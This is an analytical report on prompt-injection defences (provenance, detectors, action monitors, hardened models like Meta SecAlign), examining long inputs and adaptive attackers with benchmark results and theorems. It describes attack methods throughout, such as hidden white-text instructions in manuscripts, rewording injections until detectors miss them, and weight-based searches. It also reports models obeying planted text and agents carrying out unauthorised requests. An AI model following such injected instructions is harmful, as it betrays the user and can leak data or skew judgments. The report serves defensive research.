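# Do defences against prompt injection hold up in long contexts and against adaptive attackers?

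## How prompt injection works and what the defences do

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. An attacker places instructions in text the model will read, and the model follows them instead of the user's. In direct injection, attackers type the instructions into the chat box themselves. This report covers only indirect injection, where the instructions arrive inside a document, a web page, an email or the output of a software tool, and the person they harm may never see them. Developers have built many defences, most of which did well in tests on short texts against attacks copied from earlier publications. Those tests don't show how well the defences work on inputs hundreds of pages long, or against attackers who study a defence before writing their attack.

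In a harmless example, a conference uses a language model to help review submissions. The organisers instruct the model to list each paper's strengths and weaknesses and rate the paper from 1 to 9. One author adds a sentence to the manuscript asking for a high rating, in white type on a white page. Human readers can't see the sentence, but the software that extracts the text ignores colour, so the model receives it with the rest of the paper. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for long inputs, cites press reports of authors who did this in real submissions.

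The trick can work because the application joins the organisers' instruction and the manuscript into a single text before the model receives them. Another program splits that text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Its developers have trained it to act on instructions in the sequence, so a request for a high rating makes a high rating more likely, whoever wrote it. The application can put a heading or a special marker between the instruction and the manuscript, but the marker is also made of tokens, and its effect on the model depends on training. Database programmers dealt with a similar problem long ago by sending commands and data through separate channels. A language model has only one channel, and the University of Illinois'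 *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) attributes the attack to this mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted content.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, someone other than the user targets a model through the text it processes, whereas researchers had at first assumed that the attacker would be the user. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They argued that processing text fetched from outside amounts to running a stranger's program. Attackers can leave the text on a web page or in a code repository for a model to retrieve, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it themselves. The harms they listed include theft of private data, fraud, messages that copy themselves from one mailbox to the next,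 and slanted summaries, a category that includes the flattered manuscript. They also noted that the attack takes less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine-learning systems, and requires almost no control over the model.

### How much a model now reads at once

The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. In late 2026, the leading developers set it at about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) give Gemini 4 Argon a limit of 1,048,576 tokens for input and output combined, and Google set the same limit for Gemini 4 Neon in November.

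Google opened a two-million-token context window to all developers in June 2024, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 1.5 Pro now offers a 2M token context window for devs* (2024). Million-token windows have since become ordinary, and even Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model in Anthropic's current range, has one.

Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. Google's *Long context* equates a million tokens with eight average-length English novels or 50,000 lines of code. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words, so a million tokens hold 600,000 to 800,000 words, or about 3,000 to 4,000 emails of 200 words each. A planted sentence of 40 tokens makes up 0.4 per cent of a 10,000-token conference paper and 0.004 per cent of a full million-token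 window.

Agents are models that act through tools such as email, a browser or a code runner. Each page an agent opens and each result a tool returns is added to its context window, so the window fills up as the agent works, even though users seldom paste in 2,500 pages by hand. Much of that text comes from people the user doesn't know.

### Four families of defence

Defences differ mainly in whether they examine the origin of the text, the text itself, or the action the model is about to take. A fourth family changes the model instead.

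Provenance is a record of where each piece of text or data came from. A defence based on provenance labels everything the model handles with its source, and a policy written in advance specifies what material from each source may influence. The defence depends on correct labels that persist when the model copies or summarises material, and on a policy that fits the task. It does not need to recognise attacks, so in principle a cleverly worded injection is no more effective than a crude one. At the conference, such a policy could stop anything in a manuscript from triggering an email. It could do little to protect the rating, because the rating is supposed to depend on what the manuscript contains.

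Inspection defences examine the input text. A detector labels an input as containing an injection or not, and a filter removes suspect or irrelevant passages before the model reads the rest. Many detectors are small models that accept far less text than the model they protect, so the software first splits a long input into pieces (chunking) and checks them one by one. Processing the entire input a second time adds to the cost, though the addition can be small. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for classification and similar work at prices from $0.10 per million input tokens, against $8 for Fable 5.2. A detector doesn't need the user's task, but it must be able to recognise injections, which it usually learns to do from examples. A filter that keeps only relevant passages needs the task as well. Both can make mistakes on harmless text, since manuals contain many commands and a paper about prompt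 injection will quote some.

An action monitor compares each action an agent proposes with what the user asked for, and leaves the input alone. If the conference's agent, told to review a paper, tries to forward the other submissions to an outside address, the monitor can detect the mismatch without reading the manuscript. Monitors are therefore attractive for long inputs, because the task and the proposed action stay short however much the agent has read. But a monitor that has not read the paper has no grounds for calling a rating of 9 wrong, because the organisers asked for a rating.

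Developers can also harden the model itself by training it on examples in which the part marked as data contains an instruction, and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. Many of the experiments use Meta SecAlign, an openly available hardened model. A hardened model needs no extra component and already reads the whole input, but it depends on the application correctly marking which part is data and on real attacks resembling those in training. Some developers seek a similar effect without retraining the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material.

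Which family of defences is useful depends on where the harm would occur. If an attacker wants to change the wording of an answer, as in the review, developers have to rely mostly on inspection and hardening. If the attacker is targeting an agent's mailbox or bank account, provenance and action monitors can also help, and a careful developer would probably use several defences together.

### What the tests measure

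Researchers commonly report four numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that a detector wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of attacked inputs that it misses. Utility is how well the system still does the user's task with a defence in place. The counts below are invented for a case in which the conference runs 1,000 papers through its model, 100 of them with a planted sentence, first without a defence and then behind a detector that withholds every paper it flags.

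| Measure | Invented count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, no defence | 60 of 100 attacked papers get the high rating | 60% |
| False negative rate | detector misses 20 of 100 attacked papers | 20% |
| Attack success rate, with detector | 12 of 100 attacked papers get the high rating | 12% |
| False positive rate | detector flags 18 of 900 clean papers | 2% |
| Utility, no defence | 810 of 900 clean papers get a sound review | 90% |
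| Utility, with detector | 792 of 900 clean papers get a sound review | 88% |

The attack success rate with the detector in place is lower than the false negative rate because the model ignores some of the injections the detector misses. The practical effect of these error rates also depends on how common attacks are. If 10 papers in 10,000 carried an injection, this detector would catch eight of them and withhold about 200 papers without one. Small samples also make measured rates uncertain. Liu and colleagues used 100 synthetic cases per scenario and put the margin of error at up to 9.6 percentage points either way.

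None of the four numbers shows whether the model left out part of the text it was asked to process. Suppose a user asks for a translation of some product reviews, and one review contains a sentence telling the reader to disregard the others. The model may obey the sentence, translate it, or leave it out. Leaving it out counts as a success for security, and the translation still reads smoothly, but it is incomplete. The University of Illinois researchers, working with Amazon, say such an output lacks fidelity, and they built a test that distinguishes the three outcomes. In one example, the model has to list the universities a document mentions, and the planted sentence asks which state Stanford University is in. If the answer includes "California", the model obeyed the sentence. If the list includes Stanford, the model treated the sentence as data, and if neither appears, it dropped the sentence.

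Across 48 combinations of model and defence, higher security usually came with lower fidelity, and no combination scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, kept 96.5 per cent of the planted content when undefended but obeyed the planted instruction in more than half the cases. The SecAlign training method raised security to 99.3 per cent on two Llama models, with fidelity between 71 and 74 per cent. This trade-off may not be fixed, since one further training run raised fidelity on editing tasks from 46.5 to 83.2 per cent while security stayed above 99 per cent. Until evaluators routinely report fidelity, a near-zero attack success rate could mean either that a model handles untrusted text well or that it discards much of it.

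### Attackers who adapt

All these numbers depend on whether the attack is static or adaptive. In a static attack, the attacker, or more often the researcher, fixes the attack in advance without regard to the defence being tested. In the conference example, an author might copy a sentence from a news story about last year's cheats. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, using knowledge of its design or feedback from earlier attempts. An author doing this would find out which detector the conference uses, run drafts through it at home and reword the sentence until a draft gets through.

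What an adaptive attacker can do depends on how much access they have to the model. Nasr and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker knows the design of the defence, and they distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest level, the attacker can submit any input but sees only the finished output. At the next, the attacker also sees the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens, which show whether a failed attempt came close. At the highest, the attacker has the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and can calculate which changes to the text would push the output in the desired direction. Someone who plants text in a document usually cannot watch the victim's session, but they can often test attacks beforehand by buying access to the same product or downloading the same open model.

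Nasr and colleagues also give the attacker plenty of computing power, because they want to establish whether a defence works at all. In their view, a defence that can be broken by a day of computation on a cluster of rented processors does not offer the sort of security that cryptography does. Many real attackers are lazy, so a defence that stops copied attacks is useful and worth installing, but that is a poor reason to trust it with anything valuable. Static attacks can show that a defence fails if their success rate is high, but a low rate shows only that those particular attacks don't work, and attackers can read the published tests too.

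A defence that works on long inputs may still fail against an attacker who adapts, and the reverse is also true. A detector might catch every rewording of an injection in a short email but miss a crude one on page 900 of a long document. A provenance system might work equally well at any length but have a gap in its policy that a patient attacker finds.

Few studies test defences against long inputs and adaptive attackers together. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences, but they tested prompt injection on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for agents, and similar test sets. Inputs in these test sets are typically tens to a few hundred tokens long, according to Liu and colleagues. LongPIBench has long inputs, but six of its eight attacks follow patterns written by hand in advance, and its documents reach only tens of thousands of tokens, a few per cent of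 what the leading models now accept.

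## What arithmetic and theory predict as inputs grow

Published tests stop well short of a million tokens, so predictions about a full context window have to start from arithmetic. Five short calculations cover false alarms, attacks spread over several passages, the thinning of attention, contact with untrusted sources, and repeated attempts. Each relies on an assumption that real systems can violate, which sometimes changes the answer completely. A few theorems also describe the limits of training and filtering, though most do not involve input length.

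### False alarms

Suppose software splits an input into n pieces, and a detector wrongly flags each clean piece with probability p. If the errors are independent, the detector flags at least one piece of a clean input with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Meta tells users of its Prompt Guard detectors to split inputs into 512-token pieces, so a million-token input has about 1,953 pieces. With p at 0.1 per cent, the detector would flag about 86 per cent of clean inputs of that length. To keep that rate at 1 per cent, p would have to be about 0.0005 per cent, or one false alarm in 194,000 clean pieces.

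A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent is already good by current standards. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen downloadable detectors on 7,504 short extracts from software documentation, business emails and web pages. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 had the lowest false positive rate, at 0.1 per cent. The smaller version did better on the output of simulated software tools, where it flagged none of 1,872 clean items, but that result shows only that its true rate is probably below 0.16 per cent. Demonstrating a rate of 0.0005 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would require about 580,000 clean items with no false alarms.

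The formula's weak assumption is that errors on different pieces are independent. A detector that wrongly flags one table in a manual will probably flag the next fifty too, and for a given p, clustered errors affect fewer inputs. In the extreme case, where all the pieces of an input fail together, the detector flags only 0.1 per cent of clean inputs instead of 86 per cent. Liu's data allow a small check. In one test set, 97 tasks produced 339 tool outputs, about 3.5 per task. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1 per cent of the outputs, from which the formula predicts a false alarm in about 71 per cent of tasks. The measured figure was 69.1 per cent. For another detector, PIGuard, the formula also predicted about 71 per cent, but the measured figure was 59.8 per cent. Part of that gap arises because some tasks have more outputs than others. Independence was therefore a fair approximation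 for three or four pieces, but this check does not show whether it holds for 1,953.

The damage from false alarms also depends on how the software responds to a flag. If it blocks the whole input or stops the agent, the 86 per cent figure applies. If it removes only the flagged piece, the user loses 0.1 per cent of the text on average, regardless of the input's length or how the errors cluster. Developers can also use larger pieces, which lowers n but makes an injection a smaller part of its piece. Liu and colleagues found no piece size that balanced false alarms and misses well.

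### Attacks spread over several pieces

A detector that reads a long input one piece at a time can't recognise an attack split across pieces if each part looks harmless on its own. Some detectors read overlapping windows, so that a short passage on a boundary still appears whole in one of them. Overlap doesn't help when the parts are far apart, such as on pages 3 and 900.

The brute-force remedy is to check every pair of pieces. With 1,953 pieces there are 1,953 × 1,952 / 2 pairs, or about 1.9 million, and the detector has to read about two billion tokens instead of one million. At Haiku 5.5's lowest price, the cost of checking one full window rises from 10 cents to about $195. Checking for an attack split into three parts would require 1.2 billion comparisons and cost about $190,000. Each comparison could also raise a false alarm.

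These figures apply only to a checker that has no way to narrow down which passages to compare. A search step that picks out the few passages likely to be related would greatly reduce the number of comparisons, although an attacker could then try to mislead the search. The attack works only if the protected model itself connects the parts, which may be difficult across hundreds of pages.

Sometimes recognising an attack requires evidence from outside the untrusted text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and mentions the department head's approval. Whether this is an attack depends on whether the department head approved the refund. The researchers built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed an authority to act that the user had not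 granted. Two Meta detectors that saw only the emails scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard because neither version contained the stock phrases that such detectors learn to recognise, but checking more pairs of passages within the email would not have helped.

### Attention in a long input

Language models combine information from different tokens through components called attention heads. A head gives every token a score, then uses a function called softmax to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. In a toy head where one token scores D higher than the other n − 1, which all score the same, that token's weight is e^D / (e^D + n − 1). With D = 5, the weight is 13 per cent among 1,000 tokens and 0.015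 per cent among a million.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this dilution is unavoidable in a softmax head whose scores stay within fixed bounds, because every token's weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. To keep its weight, a relevant token needs a score advantage that grows with the logarithm of the input length, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). In the toy head, D would have to rise from 5 to 11.9 to keep the token's weight at 13 per cent with a million tokens.

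| Input length in tokens | Pieces of 512 tokens | Clean inputs flagged, p = 0.1% | Pairs of pieces | Attention weight, D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 1 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 2% | 190 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 195 | 18% | 18,915 | 0.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,953 | 86% | 1.9 million | 0.015% |

In the toy head, both the user's instruction and the injected text lose weight as the input grows, so dilution alone doesn't favour the injection. If the user's instruction has an advantage of D₁ and the injection an advantage of D₂, the ratio of their weights is e^(D₁ − D₂), which doesn't depend on n. Dilution does predict that a detector reading the whole input at once is more likely to miss the injection. Which instruction the model follows depends on other things, such as position, wording and training.

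Model designers can also change the conditions that the proof assumes. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which concerns searches through a million tokens of documents, considers a method that sharpens attention by multiplying all scores by a constant times log n. If the constant leaves a 1,000-token input unchanged, the multiplier doubles D at a million tokens, and the weight falls to 2.2 per cent instead of 0.015 per cent. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right amount of sharpening depends on how many rival tokens score close to the top. Too little sharpening leaves the rivals mixed together, while too much makes the head attend almost only to the top-scoring token.

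Other designs give most tokens no weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that one such design keeps the weight on a fixed number of important tokens constant at any length if their scores lead by a large enough margin. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes another design, used in some recent models, that divides the context into blocks and attends only to selected ones at each step. An instruction in an unselected block has no direct influence on that step, whether the user or an attacker wrote it.

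Even in an ordinary softmax head, a tiny weight may be enough for a token to influence the output. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer's output can stay the same however many irrelevant tokens there are, if the layer cancels their contribution and rescales what remains. The formula is therefore a reason to test long inputs, but the attack success rate can't be calculated from it.

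### One untrusted source among many

Suppose that 1 per cent of the sources an agent reads are untrusted. If the sources are independent, the probability that all of them are trusted falls to a half at 69 sources and to 0.7 per cent (0.99^500) in a long run of 500. A rule that restricts the agent whenever its context contains anything untrusted would therefore restrict nearly every long run, and developers may be tempted to switch it off.

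In practice, untrusted sources cluster in certain tasks. If they all appear in the one task in a hundred that involves the open web, the other 99 run without restriction. But an agent that browses the web for most of its work may read untrusted text on the first page it opens, so restrictions could apply to most of what it does. The calculation also applies only to rules that treat the context as a single unit, not to provenance systems that label each value separately.

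Separate labels don't determine what an untrusted source may legitimately influence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that if a department head has approved a travel refund, a system that lets no outside text affect its actions will block a valid payment.

### Repeated attempts

If an attack succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent tries is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63 per cent. In 1,000 tries, it is more than 99 per cent. Attackers can send many emails with little effort, and a long agent run gives them many places to leave text.

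The formula overstates the risk from repeated tries against one target when some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half of all targets resist completely and the other half give way on 1 per cent of tries. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but 200 tries against one randomly chosen target have a 43 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If instead one target in 200 always gives way and the rest never do, repeating the attack on the same target adds nothing. An attacker who writes to 200 different targets still has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports this kind of departure from the formula in repeated attempts to make models break their safety rules.

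Adaptive attackers push the other way, since their hundredth try may be far more likely to work than their first.

### Longer prompts and unwanted behaviour

The best-known theorem linking prompt length to misbehaviour comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved source of text, in which the ill-behaved source starts with a small share, α. When the prompt contains text typical of the ill-behaved source, the model's predictions shift towards that source. Each such sentence raises the log-odds of the ill-behaved source by at least β on average, so enough sentences will make it dominate, however small α is.

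The guaranteed length, in sentences, is (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4), where ε is how close the model must come to the bad source's behaviour. From experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the guaranteed length is between one and seven sentences. For Llama 2 13B chat, they estimated log(1/α)/β at about three sentences, close to the length at which its behaviour turned bad. They couldn't extract the two sources from a real model, so they used a copy trained to behave badly as a stand-in for one of them.

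Trusted text at the start of the prompt helps only in proportion to its length. With the measured parameters, a 20-sentence safety instruction adds about 36 sentences to the length at which an attack is guaranteed to succeed, which is trivial in a million-token window. Generating many answers and keeping the best-behaved one helps even less. With β = 20, choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds about a third of a sentence to that length.

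The result concerns the length of the attacker's text, not the length of the whole input. Wolf and colleagues did not model a 40-token injection inside 900 pages written by other people. In their framework, an attack must be longer when well-behaved text precedes it, so a long harmless document could even protect the model. The theorem guarantees that a harmful prompt exists if α is above zero and the two sources remain distinguishable, but it gives no success rate for a planted sentence.

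### Filters that are weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that a separate filter cannot always catch harmful prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, someone could build a model and a matching source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that a sender can seal quickly but that take a long, fixed sequence of calculations to open. The model has time to open the puzzle and act on the message, but a much faster filter does not, so it cannot tell the prompt from ordinary text.

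Developers usually want a filter that needs much less computing time than the model it protects, and long inputs make that saving more attractive. But the theorem concerns models that someone could construct, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs behaves in a contrived way. It does not establish that attackers can get past a filter protecting GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and it does not cover a filter with as much computing time as the model. Two further theorems show that attackers can defeat even slower filters, but both assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, through either a shared secret or a published key. Another covers output filters, in a constructed setting where judging harm is computationally hard. None of the theorems includes input length as a variable.

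All of these theorems rest on cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved or disproved. The main theorem needs time-lock puzzles, the version with a shared secret needs one-way functions (easy to calculate and hard to reverse), and the version with a published key needs public-key encryption. A large quantum computer could break the puzzle used in the main proof, because that puzzle depends on the difficulty of factoring a product of two large primes. Cryptographers have since built time-lock puzzles on a lattice problem that may withstand quantum computers, so breaking the original puzzle would not necessarily remove the limit on filters.

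### Theorems from 2026 on injection and length

Several papers from 2026 prove limits specific to prompt injection defences. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) show in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process trusted instructions and untrusted content together without an enforced separation. This limit does not depend on the length of the input.

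In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) studied programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They proved that no such program can simultaneously be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave all safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe. Because safe prompts pass unchanged, continuity means that prompts at the very edge of the safe region must pass unchanged too. Those prompts sit exactly on the danger threshold, so they are not strictly safe. The failure is harmless if behaviour at the threshold is harmless. The theorem requires a space of prompts without gaps, and it does not apply to detectors that reject an input instead of rewriting it.

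Bhatt and colleagues predict that longer contexts make defence exponentially harder. Their supporting theorem divides the space of prompts into a grid and requires the defender to check every cell. With 25 divisions along each dimension, there are 625 cells in two dimensions and about 95 trillion in ten. But this growth is exponential in the number of dimensions, not the number of tokens, and they concede that a defence that learns general patterns may avoid it. The theorem therefore does not establish the prediction, though it is plausible for attacks spread over many passages.

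*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models developers who keep finding and repairing attacks on AI systems, with prompt injection as one example. If there are N possible attacks and the developers have at least a probability ε of discovering each one in every round, the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. A fixed context limit allows only finitely many texts, so the developers eventually repair every attack. If the limit keeps growing, they can eventually repair any particular attack and still have others open at every moment.

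A million-token window can hold only a finite number of texts, so in principle the repairs can be completed. In practice there are far too many to complete if each repair blocks one exact text, because every extra token multiplies the number of possible texts by the size of the model's vocabulary. For a million open attacks and an ε of 1 per cent, the formula gives 99 per cent confidence of completion after about 1,840 rounds, but testers would have to find 10,000 attacks on average in the first round alone. Testers need far fewer rounds if each repair blocks a whole family of attacks. If they draw one of 1,000 attacks at random each round, they need about 7,500 rounds to repair them all singly, but about 29 if the attacks fall into ten equal families that each need one repair. Majumdar and Chavan also require that repairs work and that later updates never undo them, and they cite evidence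 that further training can weaken a model's safety.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a limit that does not depend on the number of attacks. Suppose an agent faces two situations that look identical, one legitimate and one created by an attacker. Under any policy, it must act with the same probability q in both. It then carries out the attack with probability q and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates add up to 1. The proof does not show that such pairs exist in every application, since a signature or a question to the user may distinguish the two situations.

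Longer inputs can make the two cases easier or harder to tell apart. Extra context may contain the evidence that separates them, and a history of legitimate requests helped in one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments. Adding that history reduced the share of requests beyond the user's authorisation that three leading models carried out from 30 to 36 per cent to between 7 and 25 per cent. The history was genuine, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shapes the early part of a long interaction could make later requests look normal.

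## Experiments that vary the length of the input

The most direct way to measure the effect of length is to plant the same injection in the same document and change only the amount of harmless text around it. Liu and colleagues did this with the paper-review task in LongPIBench. They gave the model a paper's abstract alone, then the abstract with two randomly chosen sections, then the full paper. They kept the attack and the model the same, and changed the instruction only to tell the model to judge the sections it had received. The table gives the attack success rates.

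| Text given to the model | No defence | PromptLocate | Meta SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

Without a defence, the attack worked nearly every time at any length, and a rise of six percentage points could be due to chance. The extra text did weaken the defences that had worked on the abstract. Meta SecAlign 8B, the smaller version of the hardened model, went from stopping every attack to stopping about one in five. PromptLocate, which tries to find an injection and cut it out before the model reads the text, let through more than three times as many attacks as it had on the abstract. Attacks succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time against four other defences, even on the abstract. These were a warning in the prompt, markers around the document, a repeat of the user's request after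 the document, and SecInfer, which uses extra computation on each answer.

The last row of the table probably contains an error. All its figures match averages over the benchmark's four tasks, whereas the first two rows cover only paper review. In Liu and colleagues' main results, the figures for full papers alone are 100 per cent with no defence, 56 per cent with PromptLocate and 100 per cent with Meta SecAlign 8B. With these figures, the loss of protection would be even larger. The paper also gives PromptLocate's average as 74 per cent in the text but 45 per cent in the tables. The tables are more likely to be right, because the results for the separate tasks average 45 per cent.

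The test used only three lengths, so it can't show at what point between a few sections and a full paper the protection stops working. The same attack failed every time on the abstract, so it was not simply too strong for Meta SecAlign.

### What Meta SecAlign learns in training

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) start from a general collection of instructions, many of them paired with data. For each example, they insert a randomly chosen second instruction into the data. In one case, the user wants a recipe for a named dish, and the data contain the word "omelette" followed by a question about the history of yoga.

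The original model then writes two answers. The preferred answer responds to the user's instruction with the clean data, so it is an omelette recipe. The rejected answer responds only to the inserted instruction, so it is about yoga. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Each example adds −log σ(β(r₁ − r₂)) to the loss that training minimises. Here r₁ is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the original, r₂ is the same quantity for the rejected answer, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as r₁ increases relative to r₂. Measuring both probabilities relative to the original model discourages changes unrelated to injections.

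An earlier version of the method, SecAlign, put every inserted instruction at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that this taught models to ignore whatever instruction came last, including genuine requests from users. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way completed only 15.5 per cent of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo. Moving about half the insertions to the beginning raised the figure to 84.5 per cent. In the final recipe, 45 per cent of examples have the insertion at the beginning and 45 per cent at the end. The remaining 10 per cent also have it at the end, but imitate extra turns of a conversation.

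The resulting 70B model did very well on short tests with static attacks. The attack success rate fell from 95.7 to 0.5 per cent on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and from 14.7 to 1.9 per cent on AgentDojo. The model did much worse against an attacker who used its weights to search for effective wording. On AlpacaFarm, that attack succeeded 47.1 per cent of the time against the 70B model and 20.7 per cent against the 8B model. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection remains unsolved.

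None of the training examples had an instruction in the middle of the data, which is where many injections in long documents will be. But a position in the middle isn't enough to make the training fail. Chen and colleagues also put between two and ten injections with the same goal in each of about 11,000 news articles. The original 70B Llama model followed them in 52.9 per cent of cases, and the hardened one never did. News articles are far shorter than conference papers, so length, or a combination of length and position, is more likely to be the problem than position alone.

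### Four kinds of long document

The rest of LongPIBench compares defences only on long documents, which run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Besides paper review, the tasks are screening a CV against a job description, reviewing a code change, and summarising an email thread. For each task, Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 100 cases, building the papers section by section and the email threads reply by reply. They also tested real documents: 100 rejected submissions to ICLR 2024 (a machine-learning conference), CVs from a job site, code changes from GitHub, and emails from the energy company Enron.

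In the next table, each cell gives the attack success rate on synthetic documents and then on real ones.

| Task | Attacker's goal | No defence | PromptLocate | Meta SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | Rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 | 100% / 100% | 56% / 87% | 100% / 99% |
| CV screening | Candidate marked as qualified | 100% / 42% | 32% / 26% | 100% / 100% |
| Email summary | Attacker's link in the summary | 97% / 100% | 45% / 23% | 40% / 42% |
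| Code review | Change approved | 94% / 100% | 47% / 31% | 71% / 100% |

Meta SecAlign gave no useful protection for papers and CVs, but it stopped more than half of the attacks on email summaries. One possible reason is that the email attack has to make the model add something unrelated to the user's request, while the paper and CV attacks only have to change a verdict that the user asked for. Some of the approvals counted as successful attacks would have happened anyway. When the code contained no injection, the undefended model still approved 13 per cent of synthetic changes and 26 per cent of real ones.

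The "no defence" column may not be a fair baseline. Liu and colleagues say it shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model from which Meta SecAlign 8B was made. But in their separate test of Llama 3.1 8B, 70 per cent of attacks succeeded on synthetic emails and 87 per cent on synthetic code. The table gives 97 and 94 per cent, which match their results for another model, Qwen3 8B. If the lower figures are right, the hardening prevented fewer attacks than the table suggests. The same doubt applies to the strangest result, on real CVs, where every attack succeeded against the hardened model but only 42 per cent succeeded against what is supposed to be the original.

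Liu and colleagues also compare their results with those from three collections of short tests, where attacks on Meta SecAlign 8B succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. They describe the attack as the same in all four sets of tests, but the LongPIBench figures match those for a stronger attack, in which the planted text impersonates someone in authority. Because the tasks also differ, the gap between about 1 and 78 per cent can't all be attributed to length. The test on a single paper is better evidence of the effect of length.

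Larger and newer models were also vulnerable when Liu and colleagues tested them without a defence. The impersonation attack succeeded 68 to 98 per cent of the time on GPT-4.1, depending on the task. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI has since replaced with the GPT-6 series, produced the result the attacker wanted in 61 per cent of cases on average, compared with 8 per cent when there was no attack. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, the figures were 98 and 10 per cent.

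The GPT-5.6 result shows that a fairly recent commercial model can fail on long documents. Liu and colleagues give no matching result for short documents, so we can't tell whether length caused the failure. Their setup may also have made the attack easier, because for GPT models they put the document in the user's message, which OpenAI's models treat as more trustworthy than tool output. Chen and colleagues put their injections in tool output instead. On short texts, GPT-5 followed 1 per cent of these injections on AlpacaFarm but 52.6 per cent on another set, SEP. Labelling untrusted text correctly would probably help GPT-5.6, but it might not help enough.

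### Where the injection sits

An attacker usually can't choose how long the input is, but can often choose where in a document to put the injection. Liu and colleagues tested injections at the beginning, middle and end, with no defence in place. In code review, the attack succeeded 53 per cent of the time at the beginning, 85 per cent in the middle and 87 per cent at the end. The differences for papers (92, 100 and 100 per cent) and emails (62, 71 and 70 per cent) were too small to mean much with 100 cases, and the attack on CVs always worked.

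A detector that read only the first and last pages to save money would therefore miss injections in the middle, which work about as well as those at the end. Changing the documents' layout didn't help the defender much. Across four templates, attack success stayed at 100 per cent for papers and CVs, and between 70 and 87 per cent for the other two tasks.

### Detectors on long documents

Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on the same documents. Four were useless on the synthetic data because two flagged every document and two flagged none.

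| Detector | Clean documents wrongly flagged | Attacked documents missed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT detector | 100% | 0% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| DeBERTa detector | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding-vector detector | 0% | 100% |

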